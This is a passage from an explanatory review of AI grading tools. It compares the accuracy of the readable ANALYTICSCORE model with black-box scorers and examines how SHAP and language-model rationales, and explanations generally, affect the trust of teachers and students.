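*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance on AI into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. A readable scoring rule is the second kind, whereas most safeguards in grading tools are the first.

The simplest approach is to have the teacher mark before seeing the AI's output. The third apartment experiment gives some support for this, since the disadvantage of clear models disappeared when people made their own estimates first. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends holding back the AI's decision until the end for the same reason. Two instructors who tried the grading tool in *CoGrader* (2025) similarly wanted to review a summary of a student's report before seeing the AI's scores and comments.

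In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants on a university course graded each submission on their own before seeing the AI's draft feedback. The course's instructors had worried about over-reliance, and this order keeps the AI's draft from influencing the grade. But it also means the AI saves time only on writing comments, not on grading. A school that buys a scoring tool to reduce marking would lose most of the benefit.

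Another approach is to point teachers to the doubtful cases, as the red message did in the apartment experiment. The marking tool in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) sends items it is uncertain about to the instructor and marks the rest. ANALYTICSCORE could use the votes it already collects to flag labels that won three to two. But a flag only helps with mistakes the model is unsure of. The three-bathroom apartment got its price from a fixed sum, which gave no measure of doubt. The researchers knew the apartment was unusual because they had designed it. Flagging some answers could also make teachers less careful with the others.

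FeedbackWriter, a tool for commenting on undergraduate essays, looks more like a readable scoring rule. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026), the tool finds the passages relevant to each rubric item, decides whether the essay meets the item and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can accept or reject each judgement. The relevant passages appear beside the judgement, so checking it takes little effort.

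In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial of the tool, teaching assistants found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly reported that an item was missing. They were less likely to notice when it wrongly reported that the essay had met an item. The paper therefore suggests making the AI too strict rather than too lenient, if it has to err one way.

That advice seems to conflict with the Greek experiment, in which teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. The difference may come from what the teachers saw. A teaching assistant who is about to tell a student that an idea is missing has a reason to look for it, and the tool shows where to look. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct parts, but the grader gave only a single total, which they could accept without disputing any particular judgement. If that is right,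 a strict tool is safer when it displays separate judgements than when it displays a single mark. The Greek teachers also corrected less of the lenient errors than of the harsh ones, whether they thought an AI had made them or not, which agrees with the finding that undeserved credit is harder to notice.

The FeedbackWriter trial compared the quality of feedback and of students' revisions, not how many of the AI's wrong judgements teaching assistants missed. The assistants kept nearly all of the AI's judgements on some rubric items and overrode more on others, but those rates don't show how many of the judgements they kept were wrong.

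## How much accuracy does a simple scoring model give up?

A school choosing between a readable model and a black box has to weigh the readable model's clarity against any loss of accuracy. Student work rarely has one indisputably correct score, so researchers usually measure accuracy by how closely a model agrees with human markers.

### A measure of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers that get the same score from the model and the human. It treats a near miss and a bad mistake alike, as in this invented example with ten students and a scale from 0 to 2:

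| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Scorer A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Scorer B** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both scorers match the human on eight answers out of ten. Scorer A's two mistakes are one mark each, but scorer B gave full marks to student 3, whose answer the human thought was worth nothing. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises scorer B more heavily:

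$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that the human scored $i$ and the model scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance if the model's marks were shuffled at random among the answers. It equals the number of answers the human scored $i$ times the number the model scored $j$, divided by the total number of answers. Because the formula squares the difference between the two scores, a two-mark mistake counts four times as much as a one-mark mistake.

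Scorer A's mistakes add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The human gave three 0s and scorer A gave four 2s, so chance alone would produce that pair of scores on 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 answers. Each counts four times, which adds 4.8 to the bottom of the fraction. All the pairs together add up to 12, so the QWK is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. Scorer B's mistakes add up to 4 + 1 = 5 and the bottom of the fraction is 13, so its QWK is 0.62. A perfect match gives 1, and a scorer that does no better than chance gets 0.

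### ANALYTICSCORE on ten questions

Kim and colleagues tested their model on ASAP-SAS, a public collection of American schoolchildren's answers to ten questions in science and reading. Two people had marked each answer. The table gives the average QWK for ANALYTICSCORE, whose sum of labels a teacher can follow, and for some of its rivals:

| Scorer | All ten questions | Science | Reading: informational texts | Reading: literature |
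|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human markers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with the rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| ANALYTICSCORE | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with a few examples | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The strongest black box, a small Llama model that Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on scored answers, beat ANALYTICSCORE by 0.06 on average. ANALYTICSCORE trailed the best model in each subject by 0.04 in science, 0.08 on informational texts such as the panda article, and 0.09 in literature. These subject gaps are uncertain, since the collection has only two literature questions and Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference within any subject.

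ANALYTICSCORE was more accurate overall than GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1's prompt included the rubric and ten scored answers for each possible mark. It also beat AutoSAS, an older scorer that uses engineered language features and averaged 0.56. A readable model can be more accurate than some black-box models, though not the best ones.

Human markers still agreed with each other much more than any of the models agreed with them. On average, agreement was 0.10 lower for the best black box than for the human markers, and another 0.06 lower for the readable model. In literature, the best black box was 0.22 below the human markers, and the readable model was a further 0.09 below that. A school that worries about accuracy should therefore first ask whether to automate marking in that subject at all.

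The gap between ANALYTICSCORE and the fine-tuned Llama varied widely by question. Llama scored higher on nine of the ten questions. Its largest lead was 0.18, on an informational reading question where it scored 0.77 and ANALYTICSCORE scored 0.59. Agreement between the two human markers on that question was only 0.75. On the remaining question, which was in science, ANALYTICSCORE scored 0.06 higher.

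The language model that supplies the labels had a bigger effect than any of these choices. The average fell from 0.72 to 0.58 when an untrained Llama did the labelling instead of GPT-4.1-mini, even though the same kind of calculation followed. Training Llama to copy a stronger model's labels raised the average to 0.71. Much of the scoring model's accuracy therefore comes from the labelling step, which teachers can't read.

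### What a gap of 0.06 means for a class

Suppose a teacher marks thirty answers from 0 to 2 and gives nine 0s, twelve 1s and nine 2s. If a model gives the same number of each mark, the denominator of QWK is 36. A QWK of 0.72 then means the squared errors add up to about 10, which could be ten answers scored one mark too high or too low. There would be about eight such answers at 0.78, thirteen at 0.63, and four at 0.88, the agreement between two people.

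In this class, the gap of 0.06 means about two more wrong scores in thirty. Whether that matters depends on how many the teacher catches. A teacher who catches half of the black box's eight mistakes leaves four in the gradebook. To do as well with the readable model, the teacher would have to catch six of its ten. Readability could make up for the lower accuracy if teachers caught that many, but the experiments with visible calculations give little reason to expect that they would.

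QWK depends on how widely the marks are spread, so the gap does not mean that 6% more answers get a wrong score, and it can't be converted into errors without knowing the spread of marks in the class. If 24 of the 30 students deserved a 1, and only three a 0 and three a 2, the bottom of the fraction would shrink from 36 to 12. The black box's eight one-mark mistakes would then give a QWK of 0.33 instead of 0.78, though a teacher would have just as many scores to correct.

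Both the fine-tuned black box and ANALYTICSCORE's weights depend on many scored answers, so neither would be available for a question a teacher has just written. The realistic alternative is often to prompt a general language model, which was the least accurate of the three.

### How well the labels match people's

To check the language models' labels, Kim and colleagues had seven people judge by hand whether a student's answer stated a particular idea, using fifty pairs of an answer and an idea from each subject group. All seven had PhD-level training and teaching experience, and two were co-authors of the study. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.72 in science, 0.70 on informational texts and 0.68 in literature. Kim and colleagues consider this acceptable, but it also shows that careful people often disagree about whether a student has stated an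 idea.

The language models were then judged against the majority's labels. The trained Llama reached a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 on informational texts and 0.81 in literature. GPT-4.1-mini, which gave the slightly more accurate final scores, did about as well on the first two but reached only 0.53 in literature. The published uncertainty ranges are at most 0.02 wide, which seems far too narrow for samples of fifty.

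The models labelled partly stated ideas much less accurately than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues measured each label with an F1 score, which is 1 if the model gives a label to exactly the same answers as people do, and falls as it misses some or adds others. For absent ideas, F1 was 0.87 or higher. For partly stated ideas, the trained Llama scored only about 0.2 in all three subject groups. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.2 in science, about 0.55 on informational texts and almost 0.7 in literature.

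The overall figures look better because most labels are 0, the easy case, and because the measure squares the difference between scores, so it only lightly penalizes confusing a 1 with a 0 or a 2.

In science, people judged 3.7% of the ideas to be partly stated, while GPT-4.1-mini gave that label to 12.6%. At those rates, a class of thirty scored on fifteen ideas would get about 17 partial labels from people and 57 from the model. An F1 of 0.2 implies that only seven or eight of the model's 57 would match the 17 from people. A teacher who used the model's partial labels as a list of doubtful cases would mostly find ideas that people would have marked as clearly present or absent.

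### Newer language models

GPT-4.1 is from 2025, and stronger models have followed it. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached an agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.70 without reasoning and 0.76 with a little reasoning. More reasoning hardly helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed at about 0.79 whatever the setting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the QWK figures above, because Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious.

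Partial credit is still difficult to score. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each given ten examples in the prompt, to a much smaller BERT model fine-tuned on 669 biology answers. Its main finding is that agreement with human markers drops for answers of middling quality, the ones that ANALYTICSCORE's middle label is for.

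Black-box models may also come to need less preparation. *Alice* (2026), a benchmark of short answers in German, includes a test on the same ten English questions. In that test, models that use the rubrics and are trained on all the questions together were competitive with earlier systems that needed a separate model for each question.

Better language models would help both ANALYTICSCORE, which uses one for its labels, and the models it is compared with. The accuracy gap could narrow, or stay the same if the final sum limits ANALYTICSCORE's accuracy.

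### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin, who wants people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, denies that accuracy and readability generally conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results, where she argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. She reasons that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably readable.

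Written answers, though, have to be turned into features before a simple rule can score them, and the available evidence suggests that hand-built features represent them poorly. One example is the 2023 competition to score open-ended mathematics answers, which used ten questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023), the winners reached the accuracy threshold on nine of the ten questions. The only entry that did not use a language model missed the threshold on every question.

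The lack of any interpretable entry is limited evidence that accuracy and interpretability conflict. About a dozen teams did not build a model that was both accurate and interpretable, but that doesn't show that nobody could, and neither does the one unsuccessful entry that didn't use a language model. Rudin would expect this result if the teams had put their effort into accuracy. The judges required every team to describe its methods openly, but a full technical report does not make a large neural network interpretable.

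ANALYTICSCORE is a compromise between the two positions because it uses a language model to find the features and a simple sum to score them. Kim and colleagues suspect that the sum is too crude for some questions. Suppose full marks require at least one similarity and at least one difference, and the list of features has two of each. No set of weights can express this rule. An answer with the first similarity and the first difference must reach the threshold for full marks, and so must an answer with the second of each, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But an answer with only the two similarities must fall below the threshold, and so must an answer with only the two differences, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold.

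But a person could easily follow the rule "at least one similarity and at least one difference". The limitation comes from adding up weights, and a different readable rule would avoid it. Kim and colleagues propose exploring such alternatives, including a chain of language models that each perform one checkable step. The gap of 0.06 is therefore specific to this model, and a better model that is still readable might narrow it.

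Another way to challenge the trade-off is to ask whether simple models are easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and ease of understanding. They trained two interpretable and two black-box types of model on two problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in an American county. Participants saw the profile of a student or a house, predicted what the model would conclude, and picked the feature that mattered most to that conclusion.

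The interpretable models had no significant advantage on either task, and the participants who did best used black-box models. Some of the difficulty came from the displays meant to make simple models clear. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top as the most important when it wasn't, even after reading detailed instructions.

The simple models and the black boxes were about equally accurate by general measures. The black boxes were better only on measures tied to a particular use, such as how many of the top 25% of cases were correct. A school that can afford extra help for a quarter of its students would care about that measure, so whether a simple model gives up accuracy can depend on how accuracy is measured.

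Bell and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to scoring answers. They used tabular data, where Rudin expects simple models to do well. They also counted a model as explainable if people could predict what it would do, but being able to do that is not enough to find a wrong label.

Dai, Flanagan and Ogata (2026) did find a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in one educational setting. *What's more important when developing math recommender systems* compared models that predict which mathematics quizzes a student will get right, in order to recommend a suitable one, using data on 270 students at a Japanese high school and 1,919 quizzes. The simple model estimates how well a student knows each named concept, such as "parabola", from the student's record on other quizzes that involve it. The black box, a method called matrix factorisation, fits the same record using a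 few unnamed hidden factors.

Dai and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The simple model got 0.64, the best version of the black box 0.80, and a combination of the two 0.69. This gap is large, but simplicity may not be the main cause. The simple model ignores any concept a student has not yet met, and 95.5% of the possible student-quiz pairs were missing from the data. Dai and colleagues also used software to extract the concepts from the quizzes' wording, which misses skills the wording doesn't mention. Better features might have closed part of the gap without making the model harder to read.

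They then showed explanations of the three models to people with university degrees, who answered as if they were students using the system. Twelve people gave usable answers. They rated the simple model the hardest to understand, but they were most willing to use it and rated it, along with the combined model, the most useful for learning mathematics. The simple model's explanation was longer and included a calculation with weighted averages, while the black box's explanation left out most of the mathematics. Twelve people are too few to settle anything, but their ratings fit Bell and colleagues' finding that a simple model can be confusing once people see all of it. The ratings also suggest that people may value a model more for giving them something to act on, such as "revise parabolas", than for letting them follow its arithmetic.

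### How accurate current AI graders are

Most teachers who use AI for marking use a general chatbot or a commercial tool built on one, rather than a model fine-tuned for the question. A readable model therefore has to compete with these chatbots and commercial tools.

Researchers led by psychologists at Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the models gave the same degree class, one of five broad bands, as the human marker for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model on a fifth of the essays and included that fifth in the results, so these figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy.

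The researchers suspect that the differences between universities come from the range of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge. The models gave middling marks to almost every essay. When a person gave an essay 75 out of 100, a clear first, every model gave it several points less, and when a person gave an essay 50, every model gave it several points more. Where most essays are middling, such marks will often match a person's. This raises the percentage of matches, but it would raise a measure like QWK much less, because QWK corrects for chance.

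The models gave the same or similar marks when given the same essay again, but some commercial tools do not. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI*, tested two tools made for German schools, FelloFish and Edaira. They submitted ten texts several times each with the same criteria, including a very good text, one that missed the topic and one that refused the task. Scores for the same text varied by up to 24 percentage points on FelloFish and 35 on Edaira. Edaira also gave 92.7% to a text that described how to build a good argument but never made one.

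Critics objected that tests on ten artificial texts reveal little about real classrooms and that teachers' marks vary too. In *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht*, Mühlhoff (2026) concedes that the tests can't show how common such errors are or whether the tools are worse than teachers, but maintains that they prove the errors happen. The makers of fobizz, a third tool he had tested in 2024, seem to agree. In August 2026 they stopped offering its grading function by default because language models gave different scores to the same work, and a year and a half of development had not changed that.

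In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026), who also helped develop ANALYTICSCORE, combined 890 published results for language models on the same ten ASAP-SAS questions. The models agreed less with human markers on reading questions than on science questions in all seven versions of his analysis. How well two human markers agreed on a question didn't predict how well the models would do on it, so a teacher can't assume that a question that is easy to mark by hand is safe to automate.

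Hardy also found that GPT-type models, which are trained to predict the next word, did worse than models like BERT, which process a text in both directions. This finding is less certain. The estimate pointed the same way in all seven versions, but in four of them the uncertainty range included the possibility of no difference. The 0.37 in the paper's summary is a difference in transformed scores, not in QWK, and Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of such estimates. Many of the results also predate the models that the Cambridge team used.

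Published results may also be too favourable. Hardy reports that nearly every other study of these ten questions either left out QWK or gave results for only some of the questions, and he accuses researchers of hiding poor results. Kim and colleagues reported results for all ten, including those where their own model did badly.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A model with a high QWK on a test set can score ordinary answers correctly for bad reasons. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) examined three neural essay scorers with respectable average QWKs of 0.74 to 0.78. They estimated how much each word contributed to a score, then deleted the words that contributed least. The QWK of the scorer built on BERT stayed within 95% of its original value even after a quarter of the words were gone and the sentences were no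 longer grammatical. Adding a few carefully chosen words, however, changed the score of about 95% of the essays.

In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, an earlier study of two of these scorers, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) found that inserting false statements such as "the world is flat" raised the scores. One scorer needed only 31% of an essay's words, on average, to come within a point of its original score. The models reacted to particular words and largely ignored how the words fitted together.

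A model that looks only for the right words scores most ordinary essays correctly, because students who use those words usually also make sense. It goes wrong when a student makes a good argument in unusual words, or learns which words raise the score. The usual test could not reveal this weakness, because the test essays came from the same kind of students as the training essays.

Those scorers are several years old, and current language models handle context far better. But the Cambridge researchers found a similar weakness in 2026. All three of their models gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. Page's program counted the same kinds of surface properties in the 1960s.

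A score can also depend on something outside the student's work. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing one word of the prompt to describe the student as White or Black. The essay got 1 out of 2 when the student was described as White and 0 when the student was described as Black. A single pair of scores can't establish bias, since some tools give different scores to identical work, but a test set without such pairs would give no sign of possible bias.

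Some of these problems are visible in a readable model before anyone uses it. A teacher can see that ANALYTICSCORE's list for the panda question contains ideas about animals and has no entry for length or vocabulary. The labels could still be right for the wrong reasons, for example if the language model reacts to the word "generalist" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Kim and colleagues warn that an interpretable system can create a false sense of validity if nobody audits it.

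The weights can also reward irrelevant details. If strong students tend to mention a detail that the question doesn't ask for, training will give that detail a positive weight because it helps predict the human scores. A test developer who reads the list of weights can remove the detail, but the model's QWK would probably fall slightly.

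## Can an explanation added to a complex model earn the same trust?

A school that wants the accuracy of a black-box model could keep the model and add a post-hoc explanation to every score. Most such explanations are either feature attributions, which show how much each part of a student's answer contributed to the score, or written rationales, in which a language model gives reasons for the score. A teacher can read either kind in a few seconds. Checking whether it describes what the model really did takes much more work, and teachers may come to trust it even if it is inaccurate.

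### Dividing a score among sentences

The best-known method of feature attribution is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here, SHAP uses that rule to divide an answer's score among its sentences.

Suppose a student answers the panda question in three sentences:

- A: "Pandas and koalas each live on just one plant."
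- B: "Pythons will eat lots of things."
- C: "That is why they can spread to new places."

A black-box model gives the answer 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the tool rounds this to a 2. SHAP compares that score with the scores the model gives when some of the sentences are missing. The numbers here are invented:

| Sentences the model sees | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
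| **Score** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Sentence A adds 0.6 whatever else the answer contains. Sentence C adds nothing by itself or next to A, because without B it isn't clear that "they" means pythons. Once B is there, C adds 0.6. SHAP handles this by adding the sentences one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[f(\text{sentences before } i,\ \text{plus } i) - f(\text{sentences before } i)\right]$$

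Here $\phi_i$ is the share of sentence $i$, $n$ is the number of sentences and $f$ is the model's score. Three sentences have six possible orders. C adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes after B and nothing in the other three, so its share is 0.3. B adds 0.4 when it comes before C and 1.0 when it comes after, so its share is 0.7. A's share is 0.6, and the three shares add up to 1.6.

The teacher might see the answer with B in the darkest shade. That is a fair summary, but it doesn't let the teacher predict how the model would score a changed answer. A teacher who sees that C's share is 0.3 might expect the answer to score 1.3 without C, when the model would give it 1.0. In ANALYTICSCORE's weighted sum, a teacher can read off exactly how much the total would fall if an idea were missing. The shares also don't show whether the model rewarded B for its idea or for the word "Pythons".

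An answer with three sentences has eight possible combinations of sentences, but one with twenty has more than a million, so for longer answers the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

### Fluent reasons

A rationale for the same answer might read, "The student contrasts animals that depend on one food with pythons, which eat many, and links this to where they can live." *AERA Chat* (2024) describes a platform that uses several language models to score student answers and write rationales like this one.

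A rationale can be fluent without being faithful to how the model reached the score. The model calculates the score through billions of multiplications. It then writes a rationale by producing words that plausibly follow the question, the rubric, the answer and the score, but nothing ensures that those words reflect how it calculated the score. Rationales for a 1 usually mention a missing idea, so the rationale for this 1 probably will too, even if the model marked the answer down for being short.

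Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, found that language models often take shortcuts that bypass the deeper reasoning expected of human graders, although detailed rubrics that reflect how people grade can narrow the gap. A rationale written in the rubric's vocabulary could hide the shortcut completely.

A developer could ask the model to reason before it scores, so that the reasons can affect the score, but those reasons may still leave out what mattered. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's step-by-step reasoning did not reflect its computation even though its answers were correct.

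### Deleting the evidence

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deletion. They remove the text that the explanation marks as important and have the model score what is left. If the model relied on that text, the score should change. For comparison, they also delete random text of the same length, because any shortened answer might get a different score.

In the panda example, an explanation that credits sentence A passes the test, since deleting A lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.0. But a faithful explanation can fail the test if a student states the same idea twice, because deleting either sentence may leave the score unchanged even though the model relied on the idea.

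Bueno and colleagues used deletion to compare SHAP with language models' own choices of evidence. The models rated the quality of teachers' feedback to pupils on a scale from 1 to 7, using 15-minute transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had already rated each of the 6,005 transcripts. The researchers fine-tuned eight small language models on these ratings and used SHAP to identify the ten sentences that most influenced each prediction. They also prompted nine general language models to rate the transcripts and list the ten most influential sentences. Then they deleted the chosen sentences one by one and rescored the transcript after each deletion.

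The table shows the average drop in score per deleted sentence for the six models that the researchers also tested with random deletions. A negative number means the score rose.

| Model | Who chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model | 0.039 | −0.004 |
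| Llama 3.1 8B | The model | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but these figures only weakly support that. The largest drop in score came from deleting sentences that a language model had chosen for itself, and the average drop across all the models was almost the same for SHAP's choices (0.018) as for the language models' own (0.017). The drops were also small. Deleting all ten sentences lowered BERT large's score by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Rises and falls cancel out in these averages, so some sentences may have mattered more than the figures indicate.

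The researchers' other test favours SHAP more clearly. When they deleted the sentences that the general models had listed, the small models' scores moved much less than when they deleted SHAP's choices. That is not surprising, since a model's list is supposed to describe its own scoring and not another model's. But deleting the sentence SHAP had ranked highest for a small model often made the general models' scores jump too, so SHAP seems to find sentences that matter to several kinds of model. The two methods' lists of ten typically had only one or two sentences in common.

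The scores were poor, which matters more to a teacher than which method did best. The best fine-tuned model was wrong by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every transcript the same middling score, and the best general model was wrong by 1.02. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model would explain a score that carries very little information. The study also had the general models give only sentence numbers, so it did not test the written paragraphs that a teacher would see beside a score.

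### Do people's own reasons explain their marks?

Teachers' explanations of their own marks may not be faithful either. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) examined 400 gradings that ten expert tutors gave to secondary-school students' essays. The tutors scored each essay on ten criteria, such as plot and description, for a total out of 40. They also wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

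Talsania and colleagues calculated how much of each total score they could reconstruct from the tutor's explanation, then removed parts of the explanation and repeated the calculation. Removing one of the three most important criteria (description, depth of theme and characters) lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average. Removing highlighted passages hardly changed it. They conclude that tutors probably choose such passages mainly to justify a score they have already decided on.

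Part of that result follows from the arithmetic. The reconstruction gives every highlighted passage the mark of its criterion and then takes the average. If a tutor gave 3 out of 5 for plot and highlighted four passages, each passage counts as 0.6, and the average stays at 0.6 even after three of them are removed. Individual passages would therefore have appeared to matter little even if the tutors had relied on them heavily.

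In a separate calculation, the number of passages highlighted for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. But a tutor can highlight a passage for being good or bad, so the count was unlikely to predict the score well.

The paper is still a useful warning to developers who want a tool to quote the student's words beside a score, because a quotation can show the teacher where to look without being the reason for the score. Separate marks for each criterion are more closely tied to the total, as long as the tool adds them up to get it.

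### Effects on teachers' trust

Added explanations can raise teachers' trust. Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), in *Using Explainable AI to Unravel Classroom Dialogue Analysis*, tested this with 59 trainee teachers, who learned to analyse classroom talk with the help of black-box models. Then 30 of them, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the models' analyses, while the other 29 still saw only the results. The trainees who saw explanations reported more trust in the models and more willingness to use them, without reporting more mental effort. The trainees rated a tool that analyses lessons, so their ratings do not show whether explanations help a teacher notice a wrong score.

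Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) studied how AI explanations affect grading. According to Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, a software vendor's summary of the experiment, educators who saw written explanations gave students better feedback than those who saw highlighted words or had no AI. They were also much more satisfied with written explanations and more willing to use them, but their grading was not significantly more accurate. Written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in *AI Knows Best?* either.

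Rationales also take time to read. *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which GPT-4o scores an essay on each criterion of a rubric and writes a rationale for each score. The screen also shows how certain the score is and how well the tool's scores agreed with human ones in earlier years, and the educator has to accept or edit every score. Seven teaching assistants at a Belgian university tried it. Each rationale was short, but four of them thought all the text together would take too long to read. One said "it will not save time because, you need to read a lot more".

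Three of the assistants thought that the tool would save time on matters of form, such as language and referencing style. One said of these, "You can almost blindly accept it." The tool's quality report showed that it agreed with human markers less on language than on content. The assistants heard this but still preferred to use the tool for form. Their trust depended on what they thought computers were good at, and the report did not change it. Keulemans and colleagues accept that the rationales do not directly reveal how GPT-4o reaches a score, but count them as explanations because they help educators understand it.

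Teachers may also lose trust if the explanations change. Vinitra Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, studied models that use students' clicks to predict whether they will pass an online course. For each of four courses, she and her colleagues trained five copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The copies were about equally accurate, but their explanations for the same hundred students differed considerably. In one course, time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one copy and zero in another.

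Conflicts like this made the experts in the thesis trust models less. Three of the fifteen could not imagine models of the same design agreeing on a prediction but disagreeing on the reasons, as the five copies did.

The conflicting explanations might all be faithful, since two copies of a model can reach the same prediction in different ways. A company could therefore retrain its scoring tool and give the same answer the same score for a different reason. A teacher who noticed could reasonably ask which reason to give the student. Swamy tried to stabilise the explanations by training the models on deliberately disturbed data. This helped with one type of explanation in some courses, but did not reliably help with SHAP or LIME, a similar method.

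### Effects on students' trust

Students are judged by the score and teachers are responsible for it, so an explanation that reassures one group may not reassure the other. There are more controlled experiments with students than with teachers, and the student results conflict.

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, asked students what they wanted to know about an essay scorer and used the answers to design two explanations, a full text about how the system works in general and a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially the gap between the grade students expected and the one they got.

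Kizilcec found a similar effect in an earlier experiment, *How Much Information?* (2016), on an online course in which students marked one another's work and an algorithm computed the grade. He varied how much students learned about the algorithm. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got an explanation of how it worked. Too much information reduced their trust again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they learned about it.

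If teachers react the same way, they will care about a tool's explanation mainly when its score differs from their own. They also most need the explanation to be faithful then, because they are deciding whether to change the score.

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 155 students on an introductory computing course. The students described pieces of code in plain English, and a grader based on GPT-4 marked their descriptions and commented on them. One group first read a statement about how the grader worked and answered questions to show that they had understood it. According to the statement, the grader judged overall meaning rather than keywords and was about as accurate as a person. Beside each question, this group also saw how accurate the grader had been on real student answers. The other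 group was told only that the grader was an AI.

Afterwards, both groups rated their agreement with a series of statements, from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree):

| Statement | Informed group | Other group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I am satisfied with the grader | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

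The information made students think the grader was more accurate, but it did not make them more willing to let it grade their exams. The difference in perceived accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers compared the groups on nine statements, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time by chance. The informed students had also just read that the grader was accurate, so some may have repeated what they read.

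Both groups were already fairly willing to have the tool grade their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest this was because students on this course were used to automatic grading and could appeal to staff about mistakes. If so, a right of appeal may make students more willing than an explanation does. In both groups, just over a third of those who described a bad experience complained that the grader was too strict, so knowing how it worked did not remove that complaint.

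*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a poster at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, reports a clearer benefit. Learners' trust rose significantly when they found out about the SHAP mechanism behind the explanations of a language model's essay scores. Trust was highest among learners with moderate computational thinking, which is roughly the ability to break a problem into steps a computer could carry out. Perhaps the least skilled learners could not follow the mechanism and the most skilled could see its limits, but the result does not establish either explanation.

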